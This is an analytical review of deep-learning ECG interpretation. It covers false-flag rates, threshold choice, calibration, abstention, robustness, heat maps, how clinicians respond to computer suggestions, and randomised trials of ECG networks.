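A flag is most trustworthy when the finding is fairly common among similar patients and the network rarely reports it by mistake. When a finding is rare, most flags can be false even if the network is very accurate. The network's score is often a poor guide to whether a flag is correct, because many networks' scores are not true probabilities. Withholding the most uncertain readings removes many errors but still lets a large share through. There is little evidence that heat maps help doctors catch these errors.

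### How common the finding is

Suppose a network has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% for a finding. In 10,000 patients, it would produce these flags:

| Share of patients with the finding | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |

True flags fall tenfold between the last two rows, but false flags hardly change because nearly everyone in both rows lacks the finding.

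A doctor can make the same calculation for one patient with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A flag from this network multiplies the odds that the finding is present by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. If the finding is a heart attack and the patient has a 1% chance of one beforehand, the odds rise from 1:99 to 95:99, which is a 49% chance. For a patient whose chest pain already suggests a 20% chance, a flag raises it to 96%. Without a flag, that patient would still have a 1.2% chance of a heart attack, which may be too high to send someone home. These figures depend on sensitivity and specificity being the same in both kinds of patient, which is only roughly true because emergency patients tend to have more severe disease.

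### Many findings on one recording

A system that checks an ECG for 77 findings has 77 chances to raise a false flag. If each finding has a specificity of 99% and the errors are independent, a normal ECG has a 54% chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁷) of at least one false flag. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a specificity of 99.93% for each finding.

In practice, the errors are partly correlated. A noisy baseline can cause false reports of both atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, and a misjudged axis can also cause a false report of fascicular block. About 32% of normal ECGs would have a false flag if false flags always came in pairs, and about 10% would if they always came in groups of seven.

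Correlation does not change the average number of false flags, which stays at 0.77 per normal ECG. In the last example, fewer patients get a false report, but each gets at least seven false findings. This may be easier for a doctor to handle, since a long list of unrelated diagnoses on a healthy person looks suspicious.

Few studies report the share of recordings with at least one false finding. Kraik and colleagues tested conventional software and found false positives in 57% of the 193 misread recordings, which gives an estimate of about one in five of all 526 patients. Those patients had heart complaints, so the rate in healthy people could be quite different.

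### Choosing a threshold

Many developers give sensitivity and specificity equal weight by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) describes a network for diseases of the heart muscle. The network's threshold was set this way at one hospital and kept for six outside datasets. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues also balanced sensitivity and specificity when they set DeepECG's thresholds.

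The Youden index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which strongly favours flagging when a finding is rare. The index is highest at the score that is equally likely in patients with and without the finding, and a patient with that score has the average risk. If 1% of patients have the finding, a network using this threshold flags everyone whose risk is above 1%, which makes sense only if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 0.1% have it, a miss must do 999 times as much harm. This ratio depends only on how rare the finding is, however dangerous it may be.

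Balanced thresholds can also produce long lists of false findings. If the scores of people with and without a finding follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of both about 93% at the balanced threshold. A model that checks for 77 such findings would raise 5.6 false flags on a normal ECG, on average.

A second approach is to fix the sensitivity, for example at 95% for heart attacks, and accept whatever specificity results. Setting two systems to the same sensitivity also allows a fair comparison between them. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, conventional software detected 96% of ST-segment and T-wave abnormalities, but its specificity was 38% and only 24% of its flags were correct. When the researchers matched the network's sensitivity to the software's, the network had significantly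 higher specificity for eight of ten abnormalities, including ST-segment and T-wave abnormalities.

The most principled approach compares harms. Flagging is worthwhile when

probability × harm of a miss > (1 − probability) × harm of a false alarm

If a miss is R times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should flag any patient whose probability of having the condition exceeds 1 / (1 + R). With R = 19, that threshold is 5%. Choosing R is the difficult part. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* reports that in a study by Herman and colleagues of heart-attack detection at several centres, the false-positive rate varied from 5% to 15% depending on the threshold.

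A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another, even if the network is equally accurate in both. A false alarm about a heart attack does less harm where a specialist is on site than where the patient must be taken to another city by ambulance. A different ECG machine or different patients may also shift the scores. Suppose 1% of patients without a finding exceed the threshold, and a new machine raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, 3.4% of these patients would now exceed it. The AUROC would stay the same, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would not notice that false flags had more than tripled.

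### Whether a score of 0.7 means 70%

The harm calculation works only if the network's scores are probabilities. A network is well calibrated if, among all recordings with a score of 0.7 for a finding, about 70% have the finding. A reliability table checks this by grouping recordings by score. This invented example has 1,000 recordings:

| Score | Recordings | Mean score | Recordings with the finding | Observed share | Gap |
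|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Every score is too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised a summary of such tables called the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and observed frequency, weighted by the number of recordings in each row. Here it is 0.081, mainly because 80% of the recordings are in the first row, where the gap is only 0.04. But a doctor mostly looks at flagged patients, whose scores are too high by 0.20 to 0.30. A program can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If it gave everyone a score of 0.063, the overall frequency, its error would be zero, but it would not distinguish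 one patient from another.

#### Repairing the scores

*Confident AI* (2022) describes temperature scaling as the most popular repair. This method divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before converting it to a score. Developers choose T using labelled recordings kept out of training. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25, and a score of 0.50 does not change. This corrects scores that are too extreme in both directions, but not scores that are all too high. Platt scaling can correct both problems because it replaces z with az + b, where b can shift every score up or down.

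*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a model that, on average, overestimated the probability of a weak heart pump. On 4,092 outside recordings, its mean score was 28.4%, but only 8.72% of the patients had the condition. The researchers attribute this to the extra weight they gave to positive cases in training. The model's Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.121. Giving every patient a probability of 8.72% would have produced a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.080.

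Platt scaling lowered the mean score to 8.6% and the Brier score to 0.061. The network flagged the same patients as before, so sensitivity and specificity stayed at 81%. Before scaling, a score just above the original threshold of 0.45 corresponded to a real risk of only about 10%.

In that study, a correction fitted at the original hospital also worked elsewhere. It will not always do so, and a hospital may need to refit a and b on its own labelled recordings. A few hundred recordings could be enough for common findings, but if a finding is present in 0.1% of patients, a hospital would need about 50,000 consecutive recordings to collect 50 positive cases.

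#### What researchers have measured

Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, provide some of the most direct evidence on ordinary ECG reading. They trained networks to report nine findings on the Chinese CPSC2018 recordings and tested them on other recordings from the same source, on 4,301 recordings from Georgia and on PTB-XL. They compared a single network with an ensemble and with dropout sampling. The ensemble averaged the scores of 15 copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. Dropout sampling ran one network 15 times, with a different random selection of its parts switched off each time, and averaged the results. The table gives the expected calibration error.

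| Method | Same Chinese source | Georgia | PTB-XL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single network | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.045 |

The single network was overconfident, and its error more than doubled on outside recordings. Averaging copies of the network helps because their average score is nearer the middle when they disagree. The ensemble stayed well calibrated even though its F1 fell from 0.856 to 0.736 in Georgia and 0.699 on PTB-XL. Barandas and colleagues had already removed many sinus-rhythm recordings from PTB-XL because the label meant something different there.

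An average over findings can hide problems with calibration, as it can with accuracy. *Evaluator-Dependent Patient-Adaptive ECG Lead-Channel Allocation* (2026) compared choosing leads for each patient with using a fixed set. Choosing leads for each patient gave a lower calibration error for infarction, conduction problems, enlarged chambers, and ST-segment and T-wave changes, but a higher error for normal ECGs.

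Large-scale pretraining does not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities either. *Manifold-Informed Neural Networks for Low-Label ECG Electrolyte Inference* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.124 for ECGFounder in detecting abnormal potassium levels. That task concerns a hidden condition, so the error could be lower for findings visible on the ECG.

### Withholding uncertain readings

An ensemble's average score of 0.5 can arise in two ways. The recording may be ambiguous, so that all copies of the model score it near 0.5. Or it may be unlike the training data, so that half the copies score it 0.05 and the other half 0.95. More training data could help only in the second case.

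Researchers distinguish the two cases using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for a probability of 0 or 1. They calculate the entropy of the average score and subtract the average entropy of the individual scores. The difference measures how much the copies disagree. It is 1 − 1 = 0 in the ambiguous case and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 in the unfamiliar case.

The system can then withhold its reading when uncertainty is too high and leave the recording to a doctor. Barandas and colleagues set an uncertainty limit that withheld readings for 15% of the training recordings, and applied it to the ensemble in all three tests. The last two columns are calculated from their published rates.

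| Test recordings | Withheld | F1, all | F1, remainder | Wrong readings, all | Wrong readings, remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same Chinese source | 20.7% | 0.856 | 0.915 | 20% | 11% |
| Georgia | 38.5% | 0.736 | 0.844 | 35% | 19% |
| PTB-XL | 31.7% | 0.699 | 0.795 | 39% | 25% |

The system withheld more readings where it was less accurate, as a hospital would want. But even after it withheld 38.5% of the Georgia recordings, its F1 on the rest was slightly lower than its F1 on the full set of Chinese recordings. In each test, it failed to withhold between a third and a half of the wrong readings. Many of the readings it did withhold were correct, including 45% of those from the Chinese source, so doctors would spend part of their time checking recordings the network had read correctly.

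Withholding uncertain results has helped more in other tasks. In *A Simple Probabilistic Model for Uncertainty Estimation* (2018), which separated atrial fibrillation from other rhythms, withholding the least certain 10% of recordings cut errors from 58 to 16. *Are single lead consumer ECG devices enough* measured QT intervals on recordings from a handheld device. After the researchers withheld 11% as unreliable, the remaining measurements showed excellent agreement with the reference. Both tasks are narrower than a nine-finding report, in which an error in any one finding makes the whole reading wrong.

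*Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2021) found that cardiologists agreed less often on the recordings about which the network was most uncertain. One doctor's review of such a recording may therefore not settle the diagnosis.

Withholding a whole report because of one doubtful finding also wastes information. Interference in a single chest lead can make an infarct hard to judge while leaving the rhythm clear. *Reliable Multi-label Classification* (2019) describes a method for partial abstention, in which the system reports the findings with high enough confidence and withholds the others. This seems better suited to ECGs than the all-or-nothing rule, although a doctor would need to see clearly which findings the system had withheld.

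#### Diagnoses the network has never seen

A network can only report findings on its list. Barandas and colleagues tested their nine-finding ensemble on recordings with other diagnoses, 2,214 with infarcts and 1,553 with enlarged or thickened chambers. None of these recordings had any of the nine findings. The system withheld its reading for 63% of the infarct recordings and 67% of the others, but reported on the remaining third or so as usual. A doctor who took such a report as complete could miss an infarct.

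The ensemble's uncertainty separated unfamiliar from familiar recordings with an AUROC of at most 0.79. Two methods designed to detect unusual data, isolation forest and local outlier factor, scored 0.52 and 0.50 on the infarcts, which is close to chance. An infarct changes only part of the tracing, so these recordings are harder to recognize as unfamiliar than data that look entirely different, such as a signal from a disconnected electrode.

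#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. The developer takes labelled recordings that the network has not trained on and, for each, calculates 1 minus the score the network gave the correct answer. With 99 recordings and a target of 90%, the developer sorts these values and takes the 90th smallest as the limit. For a new recording, the system keeps every answer for which 1 minus the score is at or below the limit.

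If the limit is 0.7 and atrial fibrillation scores 0.8, the value is 0.2 for "present" and 0.8 for "absent", so the system reports only "present". If atrial fibrillation scores 0.5, both values are 0.5, so the system reports that either answer is possible. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the set of reported answers contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the network is.

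That average can hide a useless system, such as one that always answers "absent" for a rare finding. Developers can prevent this by setting separate limits for patients with and without the finding, but the system may then give many undecided answers. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) took this approach with electrical signals from the uterus. Its system came close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the answers were undecided, meaning they included both possibilities.

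The guarantee also requires new patients to come from the same population as the labelled ones. In a study of kidney disease, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five models met a 90% target on the original data, but all five fell below 30% on a different group of patients. Even within one population, the guarantee is an average over all the labelled sets a hospital might have drawn, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can give much poorer results. A hospital would therefore need a large labelled set of its own, and would have to recheck the error rate when its patients or machines change.

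### Noise, swapped electrodes and artificial perturbations

Moderate noise does not necessarily stop a network from recognising a rhythm. *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) took a network trained on two million ECGs and tested it on PTB-XL recordings that experts had marked as noisy. The network still recognised atrial fibrillation reliably, and neither baseline drift nor electrode problems measurably lowered its accuracy. However, only six recordings had electrode problems. Atrial fibrillation also affects every lead, so the result may not apply to a small ST elevation in two or three leads. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise* (2021) found that noise affected some networks more than others, and recommended testing each combination of network and dataset.

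A network can have a good overall score and still be much less accurate on poor-quality recordings. *ECG-FM* describes its network as resilient to noise because the network performed well on a test set in which 12.4% of the recordings were of poor quality. But a network that was right on 98% of the good recordings in that set and only 80% of the poor ones would still have an overall accuracy of about 96%.

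Leaving out unreadable recordings inflates reported accuracy, as leaving out disputed ones does. It also hides how many patients get no usable result. The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* recommends that researchers report how many recordings their systems reject and why.

Swapped electrodes can produce a tracing that is clean but wrong. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I is inverted, leads II and III switch places, as do aVR and aVL, and the chest leads stay the same. The inverted lead I can look like an abnormal axis or an old infarct. *Arrhythmia Classification from the Abductive Interpretation of Short Single-Lead ECG Records* (2017) reported that its software was more likely to call inverted recordings abnormal, and added a step to detect them.

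Developers can simulate this error exactly, since it only rearranges the leads and changes signs. A misplaced chest electrode is harder to simulate because nobody recorded the voltage at that position. *LVCG* (2026) approximated such errors by rotating the directions of the leads in a mathematical model of the heart's electrical activity. Its network lost little accuracy under moderate rotations but a great deal under extreme ones, such as 150 degrees. The researchers have not tested it on recordings from electrodes that were actually misplaced.

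#### Perturbations designed to mislead

An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to a recording that someone has calculated to produce a wrong answer. The attacker adjusts the voltages, usually in many small steps, to increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the network's weights. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) introduced a way to make these changes smooth, so that a single-lead tracing still looks natural to a doctor. According to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, some perturbations can cause a network to give a wrong answer on any recording they are added to.

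A simplified network shows why changes this small can matter. Suppose its raw output is a weighted sum of all 60,000 readings in a ten-second ECG, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Raising every reading that has a positive weight by 0.01 millivolts, and lowering every other reading by the same amount, adds 60,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 6 to the raw output. That is enough to raise a score from 0.05 to 0.95. Random noise of the same size would typically change the raw output by only about 0.02, because most of its effects cancel out.

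Ordinary interference is very unlikely to mislead the network the way a deliberate attack could. An attacker would need a motive, such as insurance fraud, and access to the recording before the network reads it. For everyday care, it matters more that a network can give a confident wrong answer on a tracing that looks normal to a doctor.

### Do heat maps help doctors spot errors?

A heat map colours the parts of a tracing that most influenced a score. One common method, Grad-CAM, calculates which positions in a late layer of the network contributed most to the score. Another, LIME, alters pieces of the recording and measures how the score changes.

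Some maps look convincing. In examples from Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, DeepECG's maps highlight the ST elevation in an acute infarct, while those of ECGFounder and ECG-FM are more diffuse. The researchers describe these examples as qualitative and did not assess the maps across the dataset. *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* (Gliner, Levy and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed method for images of ECGs. For atrial fibrillation, the method marked the irregular QRS complexes and the stretches of baseline where P waves should have been. The marks correlated closely with the interpretations of three electrophysiologists.

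Agreement of this kind is reassuring about the network, but it does not help a doctor decide whether a particular flag is right. If a network misclassifies frequent premature beats as atrial fibrillation, the map may highlight the same irregular beats as in a true case. The map shows which parts of the ECG influenced the network's output, but the doctor still has to judge whether they support the diagnosis. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the ECG could be a warning. When Gliner and colleagues added shadows to their ECG images, the network became less accurate and some of the highlighting became wrong too. They did not test whether doctors would notice the wrong highlighting.

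Maps can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review, warns that slight noise can move the highlighted area without changing the diagnosis, and that an attractive picture can lead doctors to accept a wrong answer. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explanation methods in cardiology by Salih and colleagues, in which 43% of studies had not assessed the quality of their explanations and only 11% had involved clinicians.

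Clinicians asked about heat maps have been lukewarm. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed two physicians maps from a network that predicted a patient's sex. Neither could link the highlighted areas to consistent features of the tracing, and both trusted the network less afterwards. They asked instead for the predicted probabilities and information about the training data. The test was hard because doctors cannot tell sex from an ECG and neither physician was a cardiologist. For ECG networks more generally, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians find such maps "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, but seldom change what they do because of them.

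Explaining a network's criteria in words may work better. *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* reports six ECG features that its model used to recognise a weak heart pump, such as inverted T waves and a long QT interval. Seven cardiologists' own ECG readings became more accurate after they watched a video about these criteria. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and the study did not test whether the cardiologists could recognise the model's mistakes. To test this, researchers would have to show doctors correct and incorrect reports from the model, with and without the explanation, and count how many of the incorrect ones they reject.

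## What has happened when clinicians used these systems?

Doctors read ECGs better when the computer's suggestion is right and worse when it is wrong, and inexperienced doctors seem to follow it more readily. In randomised trials, ECG networks have led to more diagnoses of low ejection fraction, faster treatment of heart attacks and, in one Taiwanese trial, fewer deaths. But each network was designed to detect a single problem, and in four of the five trials doctors cannot read that problem from the tracing. No published trial seems to have tested a network that reports dozens of visible findings, so nobody yet knows whether such a system improves patients' health.

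### How suggestions change a doctor's reading

The first studies of how computer readings affect clinicians used rule-based software. Tsai and colleagues (2003) gave 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) 23 ECGs, with and without the computer's reading. When the reading was correct, it raised the share of findings the residents identified correctly from 53% to 68%. The share fell from 57% to 48% when the reading was wrong, but this fall could have been due to chance.

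A wrong computer reading can also affect treatment without changing the doctor's own interpretation. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a short case history and one ECG. Residents who saw a wrong computer reading interpreted the ECG much as the others did, but 30% of them chose more aggressive treatment, compared with 10% of the others.

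Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, ran a larger experiment in Brno, Czech Republic. Thirty junior doctors, half of them cardiology fellows, read the same 100 ECGs three times. In one round they had no suggestion, in another they had a single suggestion that was wrong half the time, and in the last they had four suggestions that always included the correct one. When the single suggestion was right, 89.6% of the cardiology fellows' readings and 87.5% of the other fellows' readings agreed with it. When it was wrong, 30.7% and 42.3% still agreed. With only 15 doctors in each group, this last difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

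The doctors' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. Cardiology fellows were more confident than the others even when they made dangerous mistakes.

Doctors did better with four suggested diagnoses than with none, and Novotny and colleagues recommend offering four to stop doctors fixing on one answer. But their test made improvement easy. The right diagnosis was always on the list, so a guess had a one in four chance of being correct, whereas a real program's list would sometimes leave it out. The doctors had also already seen the same ECGs twice.

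#### Who should look first

The evidence so far does not favour asking doctors to commit to a reading before they see the computer's, which some hospitals might do to prevent it from influencing them. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena, who each read 20 difficult ECGs. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, made 70% of them correct, and presented them as the output of an AI system.

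| | Residents | Specialists |
|---|---:|---:|
| No suggestion | 45% | 66% |
| Own reading first, then the suggestion | 63% | 68% |
| Suggestion shown with the ECG | 83% | 82% |

Doctors who saw the suggestion at the start were the most accurate, and did better than the simulated system alone. The residents' accuracy of 83% is surprisingly high. Even if they accepted all 14 correct suggestions, they would have needed to read an average of 2.6 of the other six ECGs correctly, or 43%, which is nearly residents' accuracy without help. Wrong suggestions would then have done them almost no harm, contrary to what Novotny and colleagues found. Different doctors took part in the two arrangements, and those who saw the suggestion first never read the ECGs unaided, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from differences between the groups.

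Cabitza and colleagues also added written explanations, 40% of which were deliberately wrong or irrelevant. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made doctors who had read the ECG first more likely to abandon a correct reading for a wrong suggestion.

Showing clinicians a certainty score with the computer's reading has had mixed results. In *SPICED ACS*, a study of computer readings for heart attacks, a certainty score improved accuracy overall. The benefit seemed to come from low scores, perhaps because they made clinicians look more carefully. High scores were associated with less accurate readings.

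Software can also help without suggesting a diagnosis. In *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues used a system that picks out relevant facts from the patient's record and shows them beside the ECG. Junior doctors' average score rose from 24.3% to 30.9%, while senior doctors' did not improve. The cardiologists changed an average of 9.4 readings from wrong to right but 7.2 from right to wrong, so even accurate background information can mislead a reader.

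#### Trust grows with accuracy

None of these experiments measured how doctors respond to a real deep network's correct and incorrect reports. Doctors could respond worse than in Brno, where they had good reason to be wary because half the suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a breast-screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the supposed AI system was right on all of the first ten mammograms. When its suggestions on later mammograms were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A network that is right on 98% of ECGs would give doctors much longer runs of correct answers.

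### Computer errors in everyday care

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish primary care study, examined 988 patients whose ECGs conventional software had read as showing one of these conditions. The reading was wrong for 89 of them (9%). Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

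A more accurate program would not necessarily have protected these patients. If it had halved the false reports to about 45, but doctors had trusted it more and left 80% of its errors uncorrected instead of 40%, 36 errors would still have gone uncorrected.

Experience seems to matter in routine work too, though the rate at which doctors changed the software's readings did not rise steadily with it. At the Los Angeles hospital that Chiu and colleagues studied, doctors with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of readings, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The groups may have read different kinds of ECG, and the study did not establish which changes were correct.

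By contrast, most of the English clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* had no faith in current automated readings, and several had learned during their training to ignore them. One described the stress of seeing a printed heart-attack warning but finding no sign of a heart attack on the tracing. If a hospital replaces such software with a better neural network, its doctors may ignore the new reports too.

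### The randomised trials

The five main trials compared usual care with care in which doctors also received a network's result. The last column gives the effect, with its 95% confidence interval where available.

| Trial | Task | Patients | Main outcome | Usual care | With network | Effect |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| EAGLE, USA, 2021 | Low ejection fraction | 22,641 | New diagnosis within 90 days | 1.6% | 2.1% | Odds ratio 1.32 (1.01–1.61) |
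| Nigeria, 2024 | Weak heart muscle in pregnancy or after birth | 1,195 | Diagnosis during the study | 2.0% | 4.1% | Odds ratio 2.12 (1.05–4.27) |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Low ejection fraction in hospital patients | 13,631 | New diagnosis within 30 days | 1.1% | 1.5% | Hazard ratio 1.50 (1.11–2.03) |
| ARISE, Taiwan, 2024 | Heart attack with ST elevation | 21,612 with network | Median time to treatment | 96 min | 82 min | 14 min faster |
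| Taiwan, 2024 | High risk of death | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.7 points lower (about 0.1–1.3) |

#### Heart attacks

ARISE is the only one of the five that tested a finding cardiologists can see on an ECG. When the network detected a heart attack with ST elevation, it alerted the cardiologist on duty, who could take the patient straight to the catheterisation laboratory to open the blocked artery. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review, reports that this cut the median time from arrival to the opening of the artery (door-to-balloon time) by 14 minutes.

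The review suggests that cardiologists responded, even late at night, because the alerts were usually right. The network's positive predictive value was 89.5%, compared with 12.9% for the hospital's Philips software. For every ten real heart attacks detected, the network would raise about one false alarm and the Philips software about 68. The review also lists a lower value for the network, 62.0%, for heart attacks in which an artery was completely blocked, probably because this definition is stricter.

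A hospital in Busan, South Korea, tested a commercial system by showing doctors its output only on alternate days, without randomising patients (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*). The 1,524 patients all had symptoms that suggested heart trouble. Average door-to-balloon time was 40.0 minutes on days with the system and 47.3 minutes on days without it. Most of the gain was in patients with unusual symptoms such as stomach pain or dizziness, whose door-to-balloon time fell from 57.1 to 42.3 minutes. For those with chest pain or breathlessness, the change was small (43.4 to 40.1 minutes) and could be due to chance.

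The patients also differed between the two sets of days. Women made up 63% of patients on days without the system and 48% on days with it. Patients on days with the system had fewer other illnesses but more urgent symptoms. Choi and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for any that nobody recorded. The proportion of patients who died in hospital was almost the same, at 16.8% without the system and 17.0% with it.

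The accuracy results come from only 118 ECGs. Doctors alone detected 41 of 60 heart attacks and raised 9 false alarms among the other 58 recordings, while the system detected 58 of the 60 and raised 14 false alarms. The published p-values (0.027 for sensitivity and 0.018 for specificity) do not match these counts. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001 for the system's higher sensitivity and at least 0.06 for its lower specificity, so the evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm.

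#### A warning that lowered mortality

The Taiwanese trial of mortality warnings provides the strongest evidence that an ECG network can improve patients' health. In the trial, described in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 39 physicians received a report and a warning message when the network predicted a high risk of death. The researchers randomised individual patients, so the same physicians treated people in both groups. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or one fewer death for every 143 patients. The benefit occurred mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90), as expected if the warnings caused it.

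The size of the benefit is uncertain. A trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, and this one had about 8,000 in each. When a trial of this size finds a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too large. The warning presumably worked by making physicians examine or monitor some patients more closely. It did not name a disease, and a long list of ordinary ECG findings might not have that effect.

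#### Low ejection fraction

In EAGLE, researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams at Mayo Clinic practices to receive the network's results or to work as usual. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reports that when the network flagged a patient, the clinician received an alert and advice to consider an ultrasound scan, followed by weekly email reminders if no action followed. The trial therefore tested the reminders as well as the network. The increase in diagnoses from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients amounts to one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients.

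The later Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, included hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Among patients the network classified as high-risk, doctors newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 13.0% when they saw its result and 8.9% when they did not.

The Nigerian trial provides less evidence about 12-lead ECGs than its main result suggests, because that result, an odds ratio of 2.12, is for a digital stethoscope. Women in the screening group had a stethoscope recording, which a network analysed on the spot, and a 12-lead ECG, which another network analysed later. With the 12-lead ECG, the trial identified weak heart muscle in 20 of 587 women (3.4%), compared with 12 of 608 (2.0%) under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.75, 95% confidence interval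 0.85 to 3.62). The trial's rules also required an ultrasound scan for every woman in the screening group, whereas in ordinary care some women with a positive result would never get one.

Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined the three trials. Screening raised the rate of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in the summary table. The low rating is more convincing because it accounts for clinicians knowing which patients had been screened and for the trials using different tests and follow-up periods. Two more trials, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, had not reported results by September 2026.

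#### No trial yet of a broad ECG reader

These trials do not show what would happen if doctors received a list of 77 possible findings for every patient. Reporting some of those findings could help patients, while reporting others could harm them. The Busan system could classify 35 rhythms, but Choi and colleagues assessed only its detection of heart attacks.

The developers of DeepECG have registered a trial, NCT06462989, which they describe as testing their networks alongside existing ECG systems. So far, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues have published only retrospective results, from recordings that hospitals had already stored. These results cannot show how doctors would have used the reports.

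### How much work the alerts create

The table shows how many flagged patients doctors must investigate to find one true case. The figures come from prospective studies listed in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*.

| Condition and patients | Positive predictive value | Flags per true case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low ejection fraction, outpatients | 4.9–6.9% | 14–20 |
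| Atrial fibrillation at other times, normal-looking ECG | 7.3–7.6% | 13–14 |
| Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an inherited thickening of the heart), 217 flagged patients | 7.8% | 13 |
| Low ejection fraction, hospital patients in Taiwan | 34.2% | 3 |
| Heart attack with a completely blocked artery, ARISE | 62.0% | 1.6 |

In the two trials of low ejection fraction where doctors decided whom to scan, the total number of ultrasound scans hardly changed. Ahmed and colleagues calculate a ratio of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09) between the groups. They suggest that doctors ordered more scans for flagged patients and fewer for others.

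The small share of patients flagged may explain much of this. If the network flags 6% of patients and doctors scan an extra 10% of those, the overall scanning rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points, perhaps from 18% to 18.6%. That is a ratio of 1.03, well within the confidence interval. Specialists can still notice the extra work. In the Taiwanese trial, the share of high-risk patients who saw a cardiologist rose from 23.5% to 29.3%.

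Heart-attack alerts demand an immediate response, so false ones are more disruptive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have a heart attack with ST elevation, and the accuracy measured in Busan applies to them:

| | Heart attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctors alone | 34 | 147 |
| System alone | 48 | 229 |

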